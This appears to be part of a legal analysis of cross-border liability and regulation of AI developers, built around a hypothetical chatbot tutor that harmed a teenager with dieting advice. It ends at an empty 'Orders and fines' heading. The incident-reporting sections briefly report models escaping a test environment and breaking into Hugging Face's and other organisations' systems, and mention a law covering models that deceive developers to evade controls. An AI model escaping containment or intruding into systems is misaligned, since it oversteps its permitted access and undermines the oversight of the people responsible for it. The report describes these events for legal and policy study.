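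The companies may also argue that bad advice is not a defective product. In *Krone* (2021), a reader was injured after following an Austrian newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, which should have said two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper. The new directive likewise excludes information as such, including the content of e-books. The student can reply that the tutor is software, that it works by producing answers, and that dangerous answers are a malfunction. This seems the better reading, since otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude most of the ways a chatbot can fail.

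If several companies are liable for the same damage, the student can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. This largely addresses the worry that the developer and the firm will each blame the other. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it is treated as its manufacturer. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes that such a company is not liable for damage caused by a part its changes did not affect.

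### Causing, contributing and being linked

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to companies everywhere, but they are not binding law. Under the principles, a company's responsibility depends on its connection to the harm.

- A company that causes harm should stop it and provide a remedy. If the developer's own chatbot had given the student the dieting advice, with no other company involved, the developer would have caused the harm.
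- A company that contributes to harm should stop its contribution, use its influence to reduce what remains, and help to provide a remedy. The developer might contribute if it knew that the firm in C was selling to teenagers, knew that the model gave dangerous dieting advice, and kept supplying it unchanged.
- A company may be directly linked to harm through its products or business relationships without having contributed to it. It should then use its influence over the company responsible, but it need not provide a remedy itself. The developer would be in this position if the firm had removed the safeguards in breach of its contract.

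A company that is only linked to a harm can come to contribute to it. In 2017 the UN human rights office advised that a bank that knows of harm connected to a client and does nothing about it might eventually count as contributing. The same reasoning applies to a developer that receives complaints about the tutor and keeps selling access. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its influence over how the model is used, so it has to consider the likely uses before release.

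The EU turned part of the Guiding Principles into binding law in 2024 with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, then cut the directive back before it applied. The directive requires companies to identify and address human rights and environmental harms in their operations and supply chains (White & Case, *Simplified, not abandoned*). According to Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026), it now covers EU companies with over 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in worldwide turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It also covers non-EU companies with over €1.5 billion in EU turnover, regardless of their number of employees.

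These limits suit AI badly because a model company can have great influence with few staff. A European developer with 2,000 employees falls outside the directive however many people use its model. A foreign developer falls outside it until its European sales pass €1.5 billion, even if it earns far more elsewhere. The directive will cover the largest technology groups that supply models, such as Microsoft and Alphabet, but almost certainly not the firm in C.

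Even for a covered developer, the directive applies mainly to the upstream supply chain, including the workers who label training data for the developer's suppliers. Downstream, it covers partners that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf, but generally not what customers do with it. The student's injury would probably be outside its scope.

The amendments also removed the EU-wide rule on compensation, so victims depend on national law. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*, fines may not exceed 3% of worldwide turnover, and companies have until July 2029 to comply.

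### When a company's conduct is the state's own

A state is normally responsible for its own failure to control a company, not for what the company does. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001) set out the exceptions. Courts largely treat these articles as a statement of customary law, although the articles are not a treaty.

The conduct of a state organ always counts as the state's own. If teachers at a state school in D tell pupils to follow the tutor's health advice, that instruction counts as D's conduct. A private company's conduct also counts as the state's if the law gives the company governmental powers and it is using them at the time. If a statute let the system made by the firm in C decide the results of national examinations, D would be responsible for those decisions, but not for the advice the firm sells to families at home.

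A company's conduct also counts as a state's own if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applies this test strictly. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States because the evidence did not show that it controlled the operations in which they happened. State investment in a developer is therefore not enough, and neither is a general law on what chatbots may say. If A's intelligence agency told the developer to make the tutor collect the political opinions of pupils in D, the collection would be A's own act.

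The American order of June 2026 shows how narrow the attribution test can be. Anthropic carried out the order, which covered only foreigners, by switching off its two models for everybody. Cutting off Americans was arguably the company's own decision. Attribution alone would not make either cutoff unlawful, since a claimant would also have to show that the United States had broken an obligation.

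Finally, a state can be responsible for helping another state break international law, but only if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the helping state did it. If A's government gave a foreign police force access to a model, knowing that the police would use it to find dissidents and torture them, A would be responsible for its help. A private sale by the developer would not be A's act, although A's decision to finance or license the sale might be.

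### Open weights changed in a third country

Suppose the developer in A publishes the model's weights. A programmer in country E uses a little computing power to remove the model's safeguards on health advice, then posts the modified version online. The firm in C downloads it, builds the tutor and sells it in D.

Under the AI Act, the developer is the provider of the original model. The programmer is far below the one-third threshold and would normally have no duties. The firm is the provider of the tutor, but if the tutor is not high-risk, the firm's main duty is to disclose that the tutor is a machine. The missing safeguards may have hurt the student without anyone breaking a rule in the Act meant to keep them in place.

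If the original model has systemic risk, its developer must assess large-scale risks. A serious assessment would cover how easily others could remove the safeguards. It has to happen before release, because nobody can recall copies of the model afterwards.

A developer that tries to protect itself through the licence may end up with more duties. The European Commission accepts a licence as free and open-source only if it allows use without restrictions, apart from terms such as credit for the original author. A developer that bans use of its model in children's products therefore loses the open-source exemption and must document the model and appoint a representative. If the developer clearly excludes the EU, the firm in C becomes the model's provider there and must publish a summary of the training data, which it has never seen.

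The student has a clearer claim under product liability law. The 2024 directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects the programmer. It may not protect a developer that publishes weights to win customers for its paid services. In either case, the firm in C is the manufacturer of the tutor, and it cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect came from a file it downloaded for free. This puts the cost on a company that profited from the tutor and could have tested it, but the student gains little if that company is small and has no assets in D.

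### A developer that withholds information

In the API case, the firm in C asks the developer how often the model encourages extreme diets, and the developer refuses to answer.

The developer already has to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The European Commission's list of required information covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, technical specifications, and training and testing data. It does not include test results on dieting advice to teenagers. A firm building on the model could argue that a known tendency to give such advice is a limitation it needs to understand, and could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission can fine a developer that breaches these duties.

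If the tutor were high-risk, the firm would have a stronger claim from December 2027. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The open-source exception does not cover general-purpose models. The text that Parliament adopted in June 2026, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adds fines for "providers and operators" that breach these duties. That wording covers model developers but may not cover suppliers of data or web services. The law firm A&O Shearman's client note *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies that integrate or modify other companies' AI to review their contracts now.

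The firm could not demand all of its supplier's information. Schnurr (2026) argues in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that each request must be necessary for a specific duty, and that a supplier should have to reveal more when its component has a greater influence on the system's risks. On that view, the developer of the model inside an AI tutor would have to reveal a great deal. To protect its trade secrets, Schnurr suggests, the developer could show sensitive results to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the customer. The Act does not yet provide for a supplier to meet its duty by going to the regulator.

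Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. These proposals would spare a small software company from answering questions from companies it has no contract with, but they would also help large developers. If the firm in C bought access through a cloud company in B, the developer would have no direct duty to the firm, which would depend on what the cloud company had secured in its own contract. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although the views are Schnurr's own.

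Whatever the developer does, the firm remains the tutor's provider and manufacturer. The firm can do its own testing of the model on questions teenagers are likely to ask, choose another supplier, or keep the tutor off the market. If it sells the tutor anyway, blaming the developer would be a poor defence against a student's claim.

A developer that refuses to give its customer test results also takes a risk, because it may later have to produce them in court. Under the 2024 directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case, and must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply. If the developer knew about the danger and hid it from the firm, that would also be strong evidence under the Guiding Principles that it contributed to the student's injury.

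## Where a claim can be brought and under whose law

The student in D may have a good claim against the firm in C, the developer in A, or both, but he needs a court with the power to hear it, and that court must then decide which country's law to apply. A German court that tries a claim over a road accident in Spain, for example, will usually decide liability under Spanish law but follow its own procedure. In an AI case, a court may be willing to hear a claim against a developer and then find that its own country's law does not cover what the developer did abroad.

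### Courts in the EU

The main EU rules on jurisdiction are in the 2012 version of the Brussels I Regulation. A claimant can sue a company in the EU country where it has its registered seat, central administration or main place of business. The claimant's nationality and home don't matter, so a Brazilian could sue a French developer in France. The French court could not decline the case on the ground that Brazil would be more convenient, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled that out in *Owusu v Jackson* (2005), a case about an accident in Jamaica.

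For harm that does not arise from a contract, a claimant may instead sue where the harmful event occurred. In *Bier* (1976), French mines discharged salt into the Rhine and damaged a Dutch nursery's plants. The Court of Justice let the nursery sue either where the salt was discharged or where the damage occurred. In December 2025 it held that Dutch courts could hear a representative action over Apple's App Store, because Apple had aimed the store at the Dutch market.

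This option covers only defendants based in the EU. For a company from elsewhere, each member state applies its own rules. German courts accept claims over injuries suffered in Germany, while French law lets people who live in France sue almost any foreign company there.

Consumers have a stronger position because they can sue at home if a trader directs its business at their country, even if the trader has no office in the EU. In *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), the Court of Justice listed signs of this, such as the languages and currencies on a website, and held that being able to open the site was not enough. But the rule protects only the person who made the contract. In *Schrems* (2018), the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems could bring claims against Facebook in Austria over his own account, but not claims that other users had transferred to him.

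If the student's parents bought the subscription, he may therefore be unable to use the consumer rule for his injury. He would then have to rely on D's national rules, as he would against the developer, because nobody in his family has a contract with it. Suing over misuse of his personal data is simpler, because the GDPR lets people sue in the country where they live.

### The law that an EU court applies

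Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurs normally governs an injury, wherever the company acted. For defective products, the law of the country where the victim lives applies first, if the product was on sale there. A company that could not reasonably have foreseen sales of that product, or of similar ones, in the victim's country can insist on the law of its own country instead.

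The firm in C sold subscriptions in D, so it could not use this exception. The developer might argue that it sold its model only to a company in C, but that would be hard to maintain if the developer offered the same model in D through its own app or knew where the firm's customers lived.

Every EU court uses these rules, even when they lead to the law of a country outside the EU, so suing in the home state does not necessarily mean its law will apply. If A were France, a French court would still normally apply D's law to the student's injury.

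In copyright cases, a court instead applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection, and the parties cannot choose a different law. A songwriter who wants protection in Germany relies on German law, which covers copying in Germany but not copying in a data centre in Virginia. Most disputes over models trained elsewhere come from this rule.

### Courts in the United States

An American court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. Under the Supreme Court's case law, a company can face any kind of claim where it is "at home", usually the states where it is incorporated and has its headquarters. A court in another state has jurisdiction only if the company deliberately dealt with that state and the claim arises from or relates to those dealings.

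A developer that sells through an intermediary can benefit from the second rule. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a worker in New Jersey injured his hand in a metal-cutting machine made by a British company and sold by an independent distributor. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no power over the British company because it had targeted the United States as a whole but not New Jersey. A Chinese developer whose model reached New Jersey only inside another company's app could make a similar argument. The plaintiff would answer that the developer, unlike a manufacturer that has sold a machine, remains involved because its servers produce every answer the app gives.

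Suppose A is the United States and the developer's headquarters are in California. The student could easily establish personal jurisdiction, but the developer could rely on forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a judge decline a case that would be better heard in another country's courts. The judge weighs factors such as the location of the evidence and witnesses, the burden on the court and the law it would have to apply.

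In the leading case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a small aircraft built in Pennsylvania had crashed in Scotland, and a representative of the Scottish victims sued the American manufacturers in the United States. The Supreme Court allowed the judge to dismiss the claim. It held that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local one's, and that less generous law abroad is not a strong reason to keep a case in the United States unless the foreign remedy is clearly inadequate. In *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), California's Supreme Court let a judge suspend claims over heart valves that a Californian company had designed and made, because the patients were Norwegian and Swedish.

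The student can argue that the most important evidence, such as training records and test reports, is in California. The same was largely true of the heart valves, and it was not enough. A judge who sends a case abroad will usually require the company to accept the foreign court's jurisdiction, as American judges did with Union Carbide when they sent claims over the 1984 Bhopal gas leak to India. A dismissal on those terms would at least stop the developer from contesting jurisdiction in D.

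### Clauses in the terms of service

People who use a developer's own app accept terms that usually specify a court and a governing law. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024 specified California law and required arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court, for most disputes unless the user opted out within thirty days. OpenAI had separate terms, without compulsory arbitration, for consumers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The January 2025 terms of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, specified the law of mainland China and the courts for its registered office in Hangzhou.

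How far such a clause binds a consumer depends on where the consumer lives. A trader that directs its business at an EU country cannot use its standard terms to take away a consumer's right to sue there. The trader can choose another country's law in those terms, but the consumer keeps the mandatory protections of their home law. An EU consumer could therefore sue DeepSeek at home despite the Hangzhou clause, although collecting any money awarded might be difficult.

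Canadian courts decide case by case whether to enforce forum clauses against consumers. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), a woman in British Columbia complained that Facebook had used her name and picture in advertisements without her consent. The Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a clause sending her to California, partly because she had no real power to negotiate and because privacy rights deserve protection in local courts. American courts usually enforce both forum and arbitration clauses against consumers.

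The student used the firm's app, so he never accepted the developer's terms. The firm's terms may name the courts of C, but he would have a good argument that, at fifteen, he is not bound by them. Courts generally do hold businesses to clauses that choose a forum, so if the firm compensated the student and then tried to recover the money from the developer, it would probably have to do so in the forum the developer chose in their contract.

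### Models trained in another country

Copyright owners have tested these rules more than anyone else. The two clearest Canadian rulings, issued eleven days apart in November 2026, can be reconciled by distinguishing the court's jurisdiction from the reach of the law.

In late 2024 a group of Canadian news publishers, including the Toronto Star and CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI asked for the case to go to the United States, but Justice Kimmel of the Ontario Superior Court refused in November 2025. The National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026) explains that American companies can be sued in Canada for infringing Canadian intellectual property even if their servers, staff and headquarters are elsewhere. According to the law firm RBS, the court found that the United States was not a clearly more appropriate forum, and reasoned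 that Canadian authors should be able to sue foreign companies at home where a Canadian court properly has jurisdiction over them. The case continues against six OpenAI companies, but the court halted it against four others.

The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). No Canadian court has yet decided whether OpenAI infringed the publishers' copyright. In the first ruling, Justice Kimmel also left open whether the alleged copying falls within the territorial reach of Canada's Copyright Act, as the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2025) pointed out.

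On 24 November the Federal Court dealt with that second question in *Clare v. Meta*, a proposed class action by four authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. Sookman reports that Justice Gagné struck out the claim. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) explains that the claim failed because the copying and training had happened in the United States. Similar claims against Meta continue in British Columbia and Quebec, where Meta has raised the same objection.

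The publishers are better placed than the authors for two reasons. First, they also claim breach of contract and unjust enrichment, which do not depend on where copyright law applies. Second, they can cite a 2004 ruling in which the Supreme Court of Canada applied the Copyright Act to internet transmissions with a real and substantial connection to Canada, even if they took place partly abroad. OpenAI collected the articles from Canadian websites, although it will say that it made the copies elsewhere. In India, OpenAI again raised the location of its servers after the news agency ANI sued it in the Delhi High Court in November 2024.

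The English court's power to hear the case was not in doubt, because the defendant, Stability AI, is a London company. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, said that Stability had copied millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in the United Kingdom and dropped that part of its case. In a follow-up decision, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court judge had the order record that the parties had "fought all the way to closing submissions" before Getty abandoned the claims, so that nobody could later say she had ruled on them.

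Getty's remaining copyright argument relied on a British rule that makes a person liable for knowingly importing an "infringing copy". An article made abroad can be such a copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model's weights met this test (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). In November 2025 the High Court rejected the argument because the model does not store copies of the photographs, and held that Stability was not liable when people in the United Kingdom downloaded the model from abroad.

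Getty has permission to appeal on the ground that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy. Tobitt (2025), a journalist at Press Gazette, reports that the judge thought the point could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the appeal as pending.

A week after the Getty judgment, a court in Munich reached a very different result. GEMA, which manages rights for German composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI's American company and its Irish subsidiary. It showed that ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics of well-known German songs in answer to simple prompts. TechnoLlama, a blog on technology law, reports that the Regional Court found infringement both in the model, which had memorised the lyrics, and in its answers. The court ordered OpenAI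 to stop and to disclose information, and left the amount of damages for later.

The judges knew that a developer cannot easily remove a text from a trained model, but they still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests filters, limits on outputs, licences and retraining as ways to comply. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

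The objection about territory was weaker against GEMA's case than against Getty's, because users in Germany could make the lyrics appear on their own screens. The two courts also disagree on whether a model can itself be a copy. Differences in the evidence may partly explain this, since a memorised lyric is easier to recognise than the trace of one photograph among millions.

### The first case at the EU's Court of Justice

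The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI may not settle the question about training abroad. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, sued Google Ireland over the Gemini chatbot. The company says Google trained its models on the sites' articles and reproduced the articles in answers between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice.

Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the judges but does not bind them, recommended on 3 November 2026 that they decline to answer the two questions on training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). There is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on the company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' special right covers.

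Even so, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, discusses the training questions at length but warns that some of his views on hypothetical points are provisional, including his view on whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar considers training generally lawful under the EU's exception for text and data mining if the developer had lawful access and the owner had not opted out.

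Szpunar treats live retrieval differently. He considers Gemini's fetching of current articles to answer a question an online use, which the publishers' right may regulate without breaching the principle of territoriality. It can infringe if, for instance, the answer follows the article's wording so closely that nobody needs to read the original. Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation. If the judges follow him, publishers in the EU will have a claim over some answers that a chatbot gives there, but the judges will not have ruled on how far EU copyright reaches training elsewhere.

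### Should copyright law follow the model abroad?

If a country's copyright law covers only copying within its borders, developers may train their models elsewhere. Some authors and publishers therefore want the law to cover any model on sale in their country, wherever the developer trained it.

Shemtov (2026), in *Against Extraterritorial Reach*, advises the United Kingdom against extending its copyright law to copying abroad. Copyright has always been territorial, and Shemtov thinks such an extension fits badly with international law. The EU attempts something similar by tying the AI Act's copyright duties to market access, but Shemtov thinks this approach rests on uncertain legal foundations and may not achieve its aims. Shemtov also expects that British rules of this kind would discourage investment and limit access to advanced models.

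The prediction about access is hard to test. Large American developers still sell in the EU, although the AI Act has required a copyright policy since August 2025. But adopting a policy costs much less than being liable for every protected work in a training set, and the British market is smaller than the EU's.

On the other side, Stephens argues in *No Surprise* that OpenAI cannot do business in Canada and also avoid Canadian law and courts. The National Law Review cites a Canadian patent case, *Munchkin v. Angelcare*, for the related principle that a company should not escape liability by setting up abroad. This reasoning is persuasive against a company that moves its servers to avoid a law, but most large developers train in the United States because they are American companies.

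American copyright also protects foreign works, and their owners can sue in the United States without first registering them there. But an owner who has not registered in time cannot claim statutory damages, the fixed awards that often make such cases worth bringing. The result would also depend on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. American lawmakers and judges would therefore decide what happens to the work of British and Canadian authors.

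A country can regulate foreign training indirectly by regulating what enters its territory, as the British import rule does. If Getty wins its appeal, someone who brings a model's weights into the United Kingdom could be liable because of how the developer trained it. But a person who uses a model through an app or an API imports no weights, so the rule would apply to developers that publish their models but not to those that keep them on foreign servers. A levy or licence fee on AI services sold in the country would treat both alike, although Parliament would have to create it.

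None of this prevents the student from relying on D's law, because his complaint is about an injury in D. The developer's decisions in A are evidence of how that injury came about. By contrast, an author who objects only to training was wronged where the copying happened.

### What a lawsuit adds in human rights law

The student could also sue in a country that has no duty to protect him from the developer. Starting a civil case there would give that state a duty to him under the European Convention on Human Rights, but only to ensure that the proceedings are fair.

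The European Court of Human Rights established this in *Marković v. Italy* (2006). Relatives of people killed in the 1999 bombing of Serbian state television, the same attack as in *Banković*, sued the Italian government in Rome. Italy's highest civil court held that no Italian judge could review an act of war. The European Court accepted that suing in Italy had brought the relatives within Italy's jurisdiction for the purposes of the right to a fair hearing. But it found, by ten votes to seven, that Italy had respected that right, because Italian law did not recognise such a claim. The case did not make Italy answerable under the Convention for the bombing itself.

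*Semenya v. Switzerland* (2025) confirmed the limit. Caster Semenya had challenged athletics rules that required her to lower her testosterone to compete. Because the rules sent disputes to a sports arbitration court in Lausanne, her only appeal was to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which rejected it. The Grand Chamber held that her complaints about discrimination and private life were outside Switzerland's jurisdiction, but it found a breach of her right to a fair hearing because the arbitration was compulsory and the Swiss judges should have reviewed the award more rigorously. Chatbot users who have to accept arbitration might make a similar argument, but their position is different because they can usually find another chatbot, while a professional runner has only one world governing body.

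A state may also have to open its courts to a claim with strong local ties. In *Arlewin v. Sweden* (2016), a Swedish businessman tried to sue over a television programme that accused him of fraud. The programme was Swedish in every respect except that the broadcaster transmitted it by satellite from the United Kingdom, and Swedish courts told him to sue there. The European Court of Human Rights found that this breached his right of access to a court.

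*Arlewin* would help the student if D were a party to the Convention and its courts told him to sue in A or B instead. The firm sold the tutor to families in D, and he used it there. The location of the servers that generated the answers is a technical detail, much like the satellite link in *Arlewin*.

### The student's three options

Suppose that A is the United States, D is an EU country and C is outside the EU.

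| Where he sues | Will the court hear him? | Probable law | Chance of collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes against the developer, but it may send the case to D; probably not against the firm | California's or D's, depending on the court's own rules | Best against the developer |
| C | Yes against the firm; less certain against the developer | Depends on C's rules, which may lead to D's law | Good against the firm, if it has money |
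| D | Probably against both | D's | Poor, unless a defendant has assets in the EU |

D is the best place for the claimant to start, because he can sue there in his own language, under a law that makes manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness. If the developer's authorised representative in the EU shares its liability, he can also enforce a judgment against the representative, since a judgment from one EU country is enforceable in the others without a separate procedure. If the developer has European customers, a court may also be able to seize what they owe it.

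Otherwise he must take his judgment to A or C. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 requires its members to recognise many of each other's civil judgments, but the United States has signed and not ratified it. Even between members, the convention's rule for personal injury covers a judgment only if the act that directly caused the injury took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a chatbot was involved, lawyers would dispute whether that act was the answer it gave in D or the choices its developer made in A.

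Under California's own statute on foreign judgments, its courts will generally enforce an award of compensation if the foreign proceedings were fair and the foreign court had an acceptable basis for jurisdiction. A judgment from D would be vulnerable if jurisdiction rested only on the student's nationality or residence, and much stronger, at least against the firm, if it rested on sales to families in D and an injury there. The developer would repeat that it had not itself sold anything in D, so the student should collect proof that the developer knew where the tutor's users were.

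He can look for that proof in A without suing there. A federal statute lets American courts order people and companies in their district to hand over documents for use in a foreign case. The judge can refuse, but a request for one model's test results on dieting advice is narrow. With those results, he could show a court in D what the developer knew before he opened the app.

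## What a regulator can do to a company abroad

A regulator in D has much the same problem as the student trying to collect a judgment, because it cannot send officials to A to make the developer comply. It has to use what the company has or wants inside D, such as customers, bank accounts or a place in an app store. The table lists the tools in order of force, with the EU's version of each for general-purpose models.

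| Tool | EU power over general-purpose models | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 of the AI Act | The developer or its representative |
| Access to test the model | Article 92 | The developer's engineers |
| Order to reduce risk | Article 93 | The developer, which has to change the model or its safeguards |
| Fine | Article 101 | Nobody's abroad if the developer has money in the EU; otherwise a foreign court's |
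| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93 | The developer and any company that resells or hosts the model |
| Blocking | None specific to models; authorities rely on other laws | Network operators and app stores |

The European Commission has held the first five powers since 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most finished AI systems. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises a system only if the system's provider also provides the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT. If D is an EU country, D's own authority supervises the tutor, because the firm in C built it on another company's model.

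### Requests for information

A written request for information is the easiest tool to use against a company abroad, because it needs no help from a foreign court. The European Commission can ask a developer for its documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and to warn of the fines for misleading answers.

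The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve, according to guidance from the European Commission. Even so, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose law firm represents model developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

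Two days later Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported, citing a Commission spokesman, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission gave the same figure on 1 September, so some coverage dates the letters to that month. It did not name the recipients. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

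In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). One likely reason is that the incidents happened during testing and at least one of the models was for internal use only.

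The AI Office has few people to read the answers. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a letter. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the Office. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines or withdrawals under these powers.

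Members of the public can also complain to the AI Office about a system that the Office supervises, which would not include the tutor. The firm in C can instead report the model's developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is for companies that build on another company's model.

### Incidents that a company must report

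A regulator often cannot ask about an incident abroad because it does not know the incident happened. Some laws therefore require companies to report incidents without being asked. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. At least three reporting laws could have applied, and they put the duty to report on different companies.

Under the AI Act, a developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, as appropriate, to national authorities, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI did tell the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. An incident is serious under the Act if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect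 fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An intrusion into a software platform does not clearly fit any of these categories, though it might count as harm to property.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies might not have to report future ones. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) doubts that OpenAI had to report even this one. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific and asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

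OpenAI did not formally report a later incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law probably did not cover the Hugging Face case. Most of its incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Another covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

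The third law, the GDPR, puts the duty to report on the victim, Hugging Face. If the intruder reached personal data and put people at risk, Hugging Face had 72 hours to notify a data protection authority, probably the French one, since the company has an office in Paris.

A regulator in a country without such a law had no legal right to be told about the incident. It would have learned of it from OpenAI's public statement, as its citizens did.

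### A representative inside the country

Regulators also want a local contact who will answer their inquiries. The EU requires a foreign developer to appoint an authorised representative before it supplies a general-purpose model there. EU law already required similar appointments under the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the rules on medical devices (Friedl, 2025).

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* lists the representative's tasks. The representative must check that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keep a copy of the documentation for ten years, and cooperate with the AI Office. The Office may write to the representative instead of the developer. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why.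 A company that sells this service may be reluctant to do so because it would lose the fee.

A developer that does not appoint a representative breaks the Act, so the Commission can request that it appoint one and can fine it. The Commission cannot fine the representative under Article 101, which allows fines only on providers of models. Similarly, an English court held in *Rondon v LexisNexis* (2021) that a claimant could not sue a GDPR representative for the foreign company's breaches.

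The GDPR's duty to appoint an EU representative achieves little against a company that ignores it. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's addresses and telephone numbers, for having no EU representative. The authority and its counterparts elsewhere had not been able to find out where the company was based.

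South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a foreign company to appoint a domestic agent only if it has total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least a million daily users in Korea. The agent files safety reports with the ministry, and the law treats the agent's breaches as the company's own. A company that appoints no agent risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The fine is trivial for a company of that size, which will appoint an agent if it wants good relations with the Korean government.

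### Testing a model from a distance

If the developer's answers are not enough, or the Commission suspects a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 of the EU AI Act requires the office to first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may ask for API access, source code, the model's weights, the servers that host it, and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, because the developer could otherwise see which issues worried the Commission and fix only those.

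These articles don't let officials enter a developer's offices, so all of this access depends on the developer granting it. Before August, the Commission could only request access. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can now fine a developer for refusing, regardless of what the tests would have shown.

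### Orders and fines

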